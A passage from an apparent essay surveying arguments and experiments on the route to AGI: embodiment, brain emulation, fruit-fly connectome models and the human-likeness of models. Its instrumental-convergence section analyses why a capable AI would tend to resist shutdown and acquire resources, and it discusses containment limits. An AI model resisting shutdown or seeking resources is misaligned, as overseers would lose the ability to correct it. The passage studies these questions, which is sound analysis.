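Watching for longer improves the estimates in the middle column, which is the same in both rows. The rows differ only in the right-hand column, and somebody has to touch the lamp to fill that in. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the middle column is P(B | A) and the right-hand column is P(B | do(A)).

The argument for bodies takes this as its starting point:

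1. Observation alone often can't distinguish one causal arrangement from another.
2. An agent that intervenes can distinguish them.
3. General intelligence requires knowledge of causes.
4. So a general intelligence needs to act in the world.

Alan Mackworth's chapter in the AAAI report relies on the contrast between watching and acting, and *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (2024) adds that the large models of its day failed to model physical interactions accurately. But a learner can find out what an action causes from someone else's intervention. Medical journals report thousands of trials in which researchers gave a drug to some patients and not to others. Cookery books, repair manuals and programmers' forums also record what happened when someone changed one thing. A reader can learn from the trials that the polio vaccine prevents polio, and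 nearly everyone who knows this learned it without vaccinating anybody. Text of this kind gives a learner second-hand evidence about the effects of actions.

When a question is new, a machine can't rely on interventions others have already made and has to act itself. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that learning about causes requires interaction, but hold that a program can get it from any environment with consistent rules. Software is one such environment, since a program that changes one line of code and reruns the tests has performed the intervention do(A). This is why Mackworth could call embodiment sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning causes.

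Ma and Narayanan extend this to intelligence as a whole, which they define as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that none of the four requires a body. In their example, a language model earns money online by selling code and data processing, with help from a cooperative person who transfers funds, verifies the account and gets past checks for bots. But the example still relies on a body, because that person does whatever the program would need one for. Their argument also depends heavily on their definition. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That reply is fair for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, but not for HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because HLMI must be able to do every task, including physical ones such as wiring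 houses.

### Brains as proof that it can be done

The case for copying the brain has the least disputed starting point of any argument about AGI:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so through physical processes.
3. A computer could reproduce those processes in enough detail to behave the same way.
4. So a computer could have general intelligence.

Some philosophers deny that physical processes are the whole story, but most of the practical dispute is about the words "enough detail". If they mean "whatever detail turns out to be needed", the argument is close to true by definition, but gives no idea of the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom tackled this in 2008 in a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, three years before their Oxford poll. They listed eleven levels of detail, from a diagram of the brain's functional parts down to quantum mechanics, and estimated the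 computing power that each would take to run in real time. In an informal poll, most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap thought the right level was one of these three:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each nerve cell fires and how strongly it affects others | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in the different parts of each cell | 10²² |
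| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in those parts as well | 10²⁵ |

The most detailed of these levels needs ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed. That is about 23 doublings, so if the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, the choice of level alone moves the date by about 46 years. A few participants wanted still more detail, so even this range may be too narrow.

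Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that above some level, finer details matter only through a few summary quantities. Engineers routinely make this assumption, for example when they simulate a bridge without simulating its atoms. But people design bridges to behave simply, whereas the brain evolved, and evolution could have made use of any chemical quirk. The assumption will remain a guess until someone emulates a brain and compares it with the original.

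Emulation is the only route that doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because it copies an existing brain. Goertzel expected in *Post-Embodied AI* that brain scanning would be accurate enough within a few decades, but wouldn't guess when a good theory of brain function would follow. On this point emulation looks better than Yamakawa's plan, which needed a theory of every brain region. Researchers would still have to understand the brain's components, though, and a scan of dead tissue shows where the connections are more clearly than how they change as the brain learns. The emulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings, so this route doesn't avoid the questions about embodiment.

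The usual reply is that artificial brains may be related to human ones as planes are to birds, a comparison Sandberg and Bostrom printed on their own survey form. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, but not that flapping was the best way to do it. Similarly, the brain shows that about a kilogram and a half of matter can be generally intelligent, which encourages people on every route, including those who ignore the brain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the aim as building intelligent machines "without any prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid", as quoted in The New York Review of Books.

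The comparison between AI and aircraft also has limits. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels and a growing theory of lift, so they knew which features of a bird they could leave out. AI researchers have no equally good theory of intelligence. The Wright brothers also got their method of steering partly from watching how birds twist their wings. Planes copied only some of what birds do; they are faster and carry more, but they can't land on a branch or feed themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, it will be far better than people at some things and useless at others, which is roughly what "non-human-like" means.

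The existence proof offered by the human brain supports brain-inspired AI less strongly than it supports a copy faithful enough to behave like the original. A design that takes only two or three principles from the brain might leave out the part that mattered. Harnad added in 1990 that it was "far from clear" what "brainlike" meant, since little was known about the brain and scientists were still arguing about what its higher functions were. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, traces the choice between those two approaches to the early 1950s. Neural networks are the great success of brain-inspired AI, but their reputation rests on results rather than their resemblance to nerve cells, which they also had during decades of disappointment.

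### The space of possible minds

Those who expect AI to be alien often argue from the variety of possible minds. Human minds differ, but they all come from one species with one evolutionary history, and they occupy a tiny region among the minds that someone could build. An artificial mind will therefore probably lie outside that region and differ greatly from ours.

The large number of possible minds would suggest that an artificial mind will be strange only if engineers picked designs more or less at random, and they don't. Almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but a publisher's next book will still be in good English. Estimating how strange an artificial mind will be requires knowing how its makers will select its design.

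Developers select a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts human writing well. This favours networks that represent what people know, want and find funny, so the result is likely to be far more human-like than a random draw.

Training on human data guarantees only that a network's output resembles human output. A good impressionist can predict how a politician would answer a question without sharing the politician's beliefs. Similarly, a network that can continue the writing of saints, fraudsters and eight-year-olds need not resemble any of them internally, and later training that rewards results instead of imitation may make it less human-like. Training on human data is therefore a strong objection to the counting argument, but it gives only weak assurance of a human-like mind. Experiments are needed to determine how human-like the resulting networks are.

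### Intelligence and goals

Claudius Gros's complaint that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's motives is a version of what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and the same skill can serve almost any goal. People can therefore infer very little about what a machine will try to do from how intelligent it is.

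The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety describes a system that researchers used to search for molecules while avoiding toxic ones. When they flipped a sign so that toxicity counted in a molecule's favour, the system produced highly toxic molecules. This small change reversed the purpose of the search without changing its capability.

Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational being would recognise what is worth wanting, as it would recognise a valid proof. If so, the orthogonality thesis fails at the highest levels of intelligence. But this argument assumes that moral facts exist and that knowing them would move any rational agent to act, and many people who accept moral facts reject the second assumption. Ma and Narayanan side with the orthogonality thesis. They count emotion and the ability to set one's own goals as human properties, and think an uncaring algorithm that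 only does as instructed could still be intelligent.

A more modest reply is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't make them all equally likely, just as the variety of possible minds doesn't make every kind of mind equally likely. A company that trains a model to be helpful has a better than random chance of getting one that tries to help. The thesis removes the hope that intelligence will bring good aims with it, but it doesn't imply that the aims will be bad.

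### What undecidability proves

Some writers apply theorems about the unpredictability of programs to AI. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained.

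The proof is short. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and correctly answers whether it will ever do something harmful. Now write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts:

- If the checker answers "harmful", Contrary does nothing.
- If the checker answers "harmless", Contrary does the harm.

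The checker is wrong about Contrary either way, and if it never answers, it has failed too. So no checker is right about every program.

The theorem establishes that for every checker there is some program that defeats it. It does not follow that there could be an AI whose behaviour no checker can predict, because no single program defeats every checker. Any particular AI, run from a fixed starting point, either will or will not eventually do harm. If one checker always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them must be right about that AI. Nobody may know which, but this is ordinary ignorance rather than undecidability, and evidence can reduce it.

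A stronger result applies to individual programs. Following Kurt Gödel, mathematicians can write a program that searches for a contradiction in a given set of axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the program will search forever, but mathematicians can't prove this from those axioms alone. Such programs are built for this purpose, though, and it would take a separate argument to show that the same limit applies to a customer-service agent or a household robot.

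Real machines also have limited memory, while these theorems assume unlimited memory. A closed computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so after at most 2ⁿ steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself, and in principle someone could run it to find out which. This is impractical even with just 300 bits, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The obstacles to predicting a large AI system are its size and its interaction with an unpredictable world.

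Engineers can also let the checker answer "don't know". A checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe is consistent with Rice's theorem. It will reject some harmless programs, which the builders can rewrite until they pass. Makers of aircraft software and computer chips already work somewhat like this. The AAAI chapter asks whether formal verification of safety is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". It may be, because nobody designed those networks to be verified, and nobody has a precise definition of harm to check them against. These difficulties are serious, but they are problems of engineering and definition that better methods could overcome.

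### Predicting a stronger player

A simpler argument for unpredictability doesn't rely on a theorem. If a novice could predict every move a chess champion would make, the novice could play those moves and be a champion too. Since the novice is not a champion, some of the champion's moves must be unpredictable to the novice. The same should hold for people and any machine that plans better than they do.

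That much is sound, but the result of the game is easy to predict. Under the Elo rating system, the expected score of a player rated d points above the opponent, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Knowing what an agent is trying to achieve, and that it is good at achieving it, can make the outcome easier to predict than the steps. For example, when a chess grandmaster rated 2600 plays a club player rated 1200, the rating difference of 1400 gives the grandmaster an expected score of about 0.9997. The club player can be almost certain who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's individual moves.

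Everyone knows that chess players want to win, but Gros said nobody could predict an advanced AI's goals. If the goal is uncertain, so is the outcome. Even a correctly predicted outcome may be unwelcome, as when a club player expects to lose to a stronger opponent.

Instrumental convergence lets us predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed the argument, and the AAAI chapter summarises it. Whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. A capable planner will notice this, so machines with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire money, computers or energy. Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who chaired the chapter, call such subgoals logical necessities for pursuing "almost any objective".

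A simple example shows where the "almost any" comes from. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is picked at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten. If staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes instead, it will prefer to stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

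This argument assumes that every goal is equally likely, as does the argument from the space of possible minds, so the objection that engineers don't choose at random applies to both. Developers could deliberately aim for goals that are compatible with being switched off. The argument also has little bearing on small tasks, since a machine whose only goal is to multiply two numbers and then stop gains nothing from a second power supply.

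The instrumental convergence argument is still stronger than the counting argument, because it requires only that the goals developers are likely to produce share a few means. Many commercially useful goals do. A system told to run a business for ten years would need money and would need to stay switched on, and its owners would probably want it to pursue both. In such cases people can foresee some of what the system will seek, even if its inner workings are alien and its final aims are unclear. They can limit its spending and test whether it accepts being switched off before they give it the job.

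## Experiments on bodies and brain models

People who think AGI needs a body expect a program trained on text to lack something that senses or movement would have supplied. Psychologists have looked for what is missing by giving language models the same questionnaires about words that they give to people. Engineers have trained similar models to act, to check whether that experience also helps with tasks that need no body.

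### Rating words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four language models to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales, and compared the answers with ratings by several thousand people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, which do not directly concern the senses or movement. Six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. For "flower", a rater might judge how much people experience it by smelling, or by moving the torso. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

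GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand or arm, but it was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is. People also agree with one another more on some scales than on others, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

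| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six passes on the scales for senses and movement, while GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini failed all of them. On touch, sight and hand actions, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always gives the typical answer will match most people better than someone with unusual opinions does.

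GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales related to sight, which include touch and ease of imagining. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, and for 26% when the researchers compared Gemini with PaLM. Pictures probably help, but the study can't show how much. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. GPT-4 nearly matched people on taste too, narrowing the gap from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05, although people's taste ratings have almost no relationship to their visual ones. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4, and Gemini failed all 11 scales for senses and movement despite its training on pictures.

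The researchers collected the OpenAI models' ratings in mid-2023, and later work suggests that some of the gap is easy to close without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings. They then measured how far apart each pair of words lay in the model's ratings and in people's, and correlated the two sets of distances. On a separate set of English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words. But when Wu and colleagues presented the training material as questions and answers, the model's ratings hardly improved. The model may have learned more about filling in this kind of questionnaire than about bodies. Its training also relied on the bodily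 experience of the people who gave the ratings.

Newer models still differ from people when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, against about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. When the models instead rated the nouns on named features, the best reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models apparently have much of the information but, unlike people, don't use it unless asked about specific features.

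The models in that study mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, though for different words. They clearly mentioned emotion and inner states too little. A camera or a robot arm would not obviously supply those, so even if the grounding gap is real, robotics may not be able to fill it.

None of these studies tested whether the models performed worse at any task, so they don't show that a lack of grounding makes models fail at something, as the grounding argument requires. People blind from birth have no visual experience of colour, yet few people would say this limits their general intelligence.

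### Training models to act

Reviews of robotics often assume that AGI needs a body. Wang and Sun (2025) write in *Toward Embodied AGI* that embodied AI is widely seen as either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it essential to bridging the gap between narrow AI and AGI. Neither review tests the claim. If learning to act makes a system more intelligent in general, a model should get better at mathematics or science after it learns to act.

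The most direct comparison comes from Google's SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It starts as a small Gemini language model, learns from recordings of human players, and then practises by trial and error. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. The researchers also retested it on three standard benchmarks, and the table shows the change from the original model's scores.

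| Benchmark | After learning from recordings | After trial and error as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The researchers call these losses minor, but performance in mathematics fell by a quarter. Training by trial and error recovered some of that loss but further lowered performance in the other two subjects. Performance did not rise above its starting level in any subject. To isolate the effect of acting, the researchers would also have to give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

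Robot training can do far more damage. Engineers usually start with a network that has learned from text and pictures and train it further on recordings of robot movements. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, explain that this often weakens the network's reasoning because the new data looks so unlike the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, since the questions are all yes-or-no. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of what it could still recognise.

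The usual way to prevent this loss of general ability is to mix ordinary pictures and text into the robot data. In the *TwinBrainVLA* experiment, the loss still occurred even with equal amounts of each. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports more success, with a model that scored slightly below the original on most general tests. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports using general pictures and text for 3.4% of the training material for the same reason. Hancock and colleagues instead wrote the robot's movements out in words and changed only a small part of the network. All these methods were meant to protect general ability from robot training, which would hardly be necessary if the training improved it.

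*Embodied-R1.5* (2026) comes closest to a positive result. After training for robot work, the model scored almost the same as before on seven general vision tests. Its scores rose slightly on two of them, one using university-level questions with images and the other school science. But if the training had made no difference, three or four of the seven scores would still be expected to rise by chance, so these results are very weak evidence that acting improved reasoning.

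So far, training on action has improved models' skill at acting, while their general reasoning has stayed level or declined. This weakens the case for citing today's robot models as evidence that AGI needs a body. It is less of a problem for the theory itself, which concerns how intelligence first develops, because all these models had completed most of their training before they got a body. Their results don't show that intelligence can develop without early physical experience.

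The evidence is better for transfer in the other direction, from text to action. Neither version of SIMA had trained on the Minecraft tasks used to test them. The first, which had learned language only from its game data, completed two types of task, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its training in acting was in English. These results fit Chalmers's argument that text already supplies much of the background a body needs.

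Training on text did not teach the models to act well, though. Without any game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of the game tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, even though the researchers tried to find good instructions. This weakness is an obstacle to HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, but much less of one to AGI that only does desk work.

World models, which are networks that generate a scene and update it as an agent moves through it, could one day give agents a cheap place to practise. The SIMA researchers put their agent into photorealistic scenes generated by a world model called Genie 3, and it found its way to landmarks although it had trained only in video games and research simulators. They report examples but no success rate, and they didn't train the agent in those scenes, so the trial can't show whether experience in a generated world improves reasoning.

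### Running a fly's wiring

Researchers who model brains expect instead that a good enough copy of a working brain will also work. A copy first needs a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the field into three parts: mapping the connectome, recording neurons' activity and building the computer model.

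Models based on the fruit fly's connectome have made accurate predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a simulation that predicted which neurons make a fly feed or groom itself. Experiments confirmed most of its predictions. Another group copied the connections in the fly's visual system, then adjusted the unknown quantities until the network could do a set task. The network predicted how identified neurons respond to what a fly sees.

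Adjustments like these make it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the wiring, so Minnick and colleagues made none. They turned the connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect equivalent of the spinal cord) into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. They took all other values from the earlier feeding and grooming model.

Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45, a rise of 7. By the model's equations, one signal arriving through a connection with n synapses raises the voltage by at most about

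0.043 × n millivolts.

A single signal would need about 160 synapses (7/0.043) to make a resting neuron fire. The average connection in this fly has about three (35.7 million synapses across 11.75 million connections), so a neuron usually fires only when many signals reach it at nearly the same time.

The researchers checked 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, using criteria for passing that they had written down beforehand. Seven passed. For example, stimulating the sugar sensors activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number of connections the same, the successful pathways stopped working. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input.

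They also put the network in control of a simulated body and released 20 of these simulated flies in nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with shuffled wiring and 7% for a random walk.

This is an impressive result for an untrained network, but the wiring was only partly responsible for it. A rule written by the researchers chose which way to turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network's main contribution to steering was a single number for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. In one arena, the researchers removed the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about smells, and the flies reached none of the three sources. When the researchers then fixed the number by hand at roughly its normal value, every fly reached all three. The experiment shows that the wiring can produce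 the right number, but not that it can guide a fly round an obstacle.

Minnick and colleagues also replayed each fly's leg commands from a starting position turned by 30 degrees, without letting the senses affect them. The flies then reached 2% of the sources in an average arena, compared with 94% when the senses were on. Behaviour in this simulation clearly depended on continuous exchange between brain, body and surroundings, as supporters of embodiment say. But a driver who repeated yesterday's steering with closed eyes from a different parking space would also miss the destination. The result shows that moving around requires feedback, but it doesn't settle whether thinking also requires it.

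### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly controlled by a model brain. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, in posts seen by millions of people.

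The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, calling the fly a work in progress and a first step. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the company combined existing models of the brain and the body, and asks how the brain controlled the legs when the system seemed to have no nerve cord. It also asks for signs of known brain activity, such as the pattern that tracks which direction a fly is facing.

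A video of a walking fly can't settle these questions, because a body can walk well with the wrong brain. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They placed a decoder trained to imitate real flies between the two, and the body walked like a fly. The decoder must have supplied the walking, since worms have no legs. The same doubt applies to any model with a trained part. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for instance, describes a controller that uses the fly's connectome as its structure but learned to move the body through training.

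Carboncopies wants the field to agree on definitions and tests before anyone announces success. Shuffling a model's connections, as Minnick and colleagues did, would be a good test to require, because a model that performs just as well afterward isn't an emulation.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The eight pathways that did not fully pass Minnick and colleagues' test help show what else an emulation needs. One carries the signal for an emergency take-off. In a real fly, the last link of that pathway is partly electrical, with current flowing directly between the cells, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added an electrical link by hand, the pathway worked.

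Other pathways failed because the model brain had no activity until something stimulated it. Some of the neurons that steer a real fly work by reducing activity on one side of the body, and the model had no activity for them to reduce. A living brain is always active, but the wiring diagram doesn't show how active each part is.

The diagram also doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. Researchers predict this from the appearance of the synapses, and sometimes get it wrong. The model treated two cells that inhibit the fly's smell centre as excitatory. It also made the signals from a different group of cells too strong, which was the main reason that 68% of the neurons in part of the smell centre responded to an odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Many stayed active after the odour had gone. As a result, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour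 even if the punishment came when the odour was absent. It learned properly only after the researchers cut the strength of one group of connections to 15% of its original value.

Chemicals such as dopamine also make brains hard to model, because they change how the same circuit behaves from one moment to the next. These difficulties can matter even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades, yet signals travel through the living worm differently from what the diagram predicts.

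Even the count of synapses is uncertain. Minnick and colleagues' fly has 35.7 million synapses, while International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports more than 300 million connections in a male fly. Most of this eightfold difference must come from how the teams detect and count synapses, because the sexes don't differ that much.

Minnick and colleagues' model is a spiking network, which needs the least computation of the three levels of detail that most participants favoured at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop. That level was enough for some of the fly's simplest reactions. The model's failures involve electrical links and chemistry, which suggests that at least some functions will need a more detailed model and much more computation.

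Biologists can reduce the uncertainty by recording activity and mapping connections in the same animal. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* mentions a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish. The MICrONS project has done both for about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and a network trained on recordings from mice can predict how neurons there respond to new videos. That network learned from the recordings, so its accuracy is not evidence that the wiring alone would be enough to predict the responses. It also covers only part of the brain and does not model how an animal acts on what it sees.

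### From a fly to a person

A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a person's has about 86 billion, so a human emulation would have to be about 600,000 times larger:

86,000,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 614,000

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | |
| Fruit fly (brain) | About 140,000 | About 460 times |
| Mouse (brain) | About 70 million | 500 times |
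| Person (brain) | About 86 billion | About 1,200 times |

Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986 and the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in 2024. The fly brain has about 460 times as many neurons, so the number mapped doubled nearly 9 times in 38 years, or about once every four years. Going from a fly brain to a human brain requires 19 more doublings, which would take about 80 years at the same rate.

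Brain mapping may now be speeding up. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of the connections in a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates about $100 million and five years for the same map. The savings come from swelling brain tissue so that cheaper microscopes can image it, using coloured labels to tell neurons apart, and having AI check the connections. According to the essay, a human brain is likely to be running on a computer in the next few decades.

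If the cost of mapping rose in proportion to the number of neurons, the human map would cost about 1,200 × $100 million, or $120 billion. This estimate is very rough. Human brains contain more tissue per neuron to image, but methods would presumably get cheaper, and the $100 million is itself a projection for a map that nobody has made yet.

Computing power is further along. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from databases of cell types and of connections between regions, not from a scan of one mouse's brain. The simulation is good evidence that a computer can run a detailed model of that size, but it doesn't settle whether the model does what a mouse's cortex does.

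Testing will also get harder as brains get larger. Minnick and colleagues could score their model because biologists had spent years switching single types of neuron on and off in living flies and recording the effects. Nobody can do this throughout a human brain, so researchers would have to judge a human emulation mostly by its behavior. Behavior can be misleading when any part of the system has learned to imitate the right behavior, as happened with the worm that walked like a fly.

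The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford University team plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the project succeeds, it would not achieve whole brain emulation, which involves copying a particular brain, cell by cell. The model might predict brain activity very well and still be unable to hold a conversation or plan a meal.

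## Experiments on how human-like and how predictable AI systems are

People who claim that AI will be unlike humans usually also claim that it will be hard to predict. Researchers have run experiments on three related questions, which can have different answers: whether AI systems represent things as people do, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether people can predict what they will do.

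### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists study how people represent objects by showing them three objects at a time and asking which is least like the other two. Given a fire engine, a strawberry and a banana, someone who judges by colour will pick the banana, and someone who judges by category will pick the fire engine. Thousands of such choices show which properties a person relies on.

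In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures of them. Each model made about 4.7 million choices among 1,854 objects, which the researchers compared with a similar number of choices by people. They then looked for a small set of properties, such as "food-related", that would reproduce the choices, and kept 66 for each model to match the 66 already found for people.

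Of those 66 properties, 38 were common to people and both models. But two properties counted as shared if their correlation was above 0.2, a lenient cut-off at which one accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. With a stricter cut-off of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's properties and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. GPT-3.5 lacked the separate properties that people had for red, white and black, but it had finer categories, such as frozen treats and hot drinks. Some of this difference comes from the object descriptions used in the experiment, which gave each object's category but often left out its colour. More detailed descriptions brought the model's choices closer to people's.

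In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) ran the same task on VGG-16, an older network trained only on photographs to sort them into categories. People relied mostly on what objects are, while the network relied much more on how they look. By contrast, the model trained only on text neglected appearance. This fits Pei Wang's argument that a machine's behaviour will differ from ours to the extent that its experience does.

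Image networks also miss the broadest distinctions people make. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) sorted odd-one-out questions by how closely related the objects were. They measured how often each network gave the majority human answer, which guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Objects compared | Networks before extra training | After extra training | Agreement among people |
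|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues built a "teacher" network that imitated human judgements, used it to generate judgements for a huge number of new pictures, and trained the other networks on the results. Before this training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. The trained networks scored higher than the human figure in the top row because the target was the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

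*Aligned Machine* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between people's comparisons and those of current embedding models, which turn text or pictures into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. Models that handle both text and pictures did best when comparing two pictures and worst when comparing two texts.

A model can also give ratings close to people's while differing from them in what it treats as similar. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of expressions such as sarcasm and slang matched people's fairly well, but that models and people agreed substantially less on which expressions were similar to one another. Chlapanis and colleagues had found a comparable gap for abstract nouns.

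### The same score with different mistakes

Two students who both score 80% may have got completely different questions wrong. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Two deciders who are each right 80% of the time will, by chance alone, both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Their chance agreement is therefore 68%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their error consistency is

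(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

Out of 100 questions, each gets 20 wrong, and they share 8 of those mistakes instead of the 4 expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they made all their mistakes on the same questions.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks on altered pictures. In two of three tests, the error consistency between people and networks was close to zero. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, despite the networks' different designs.

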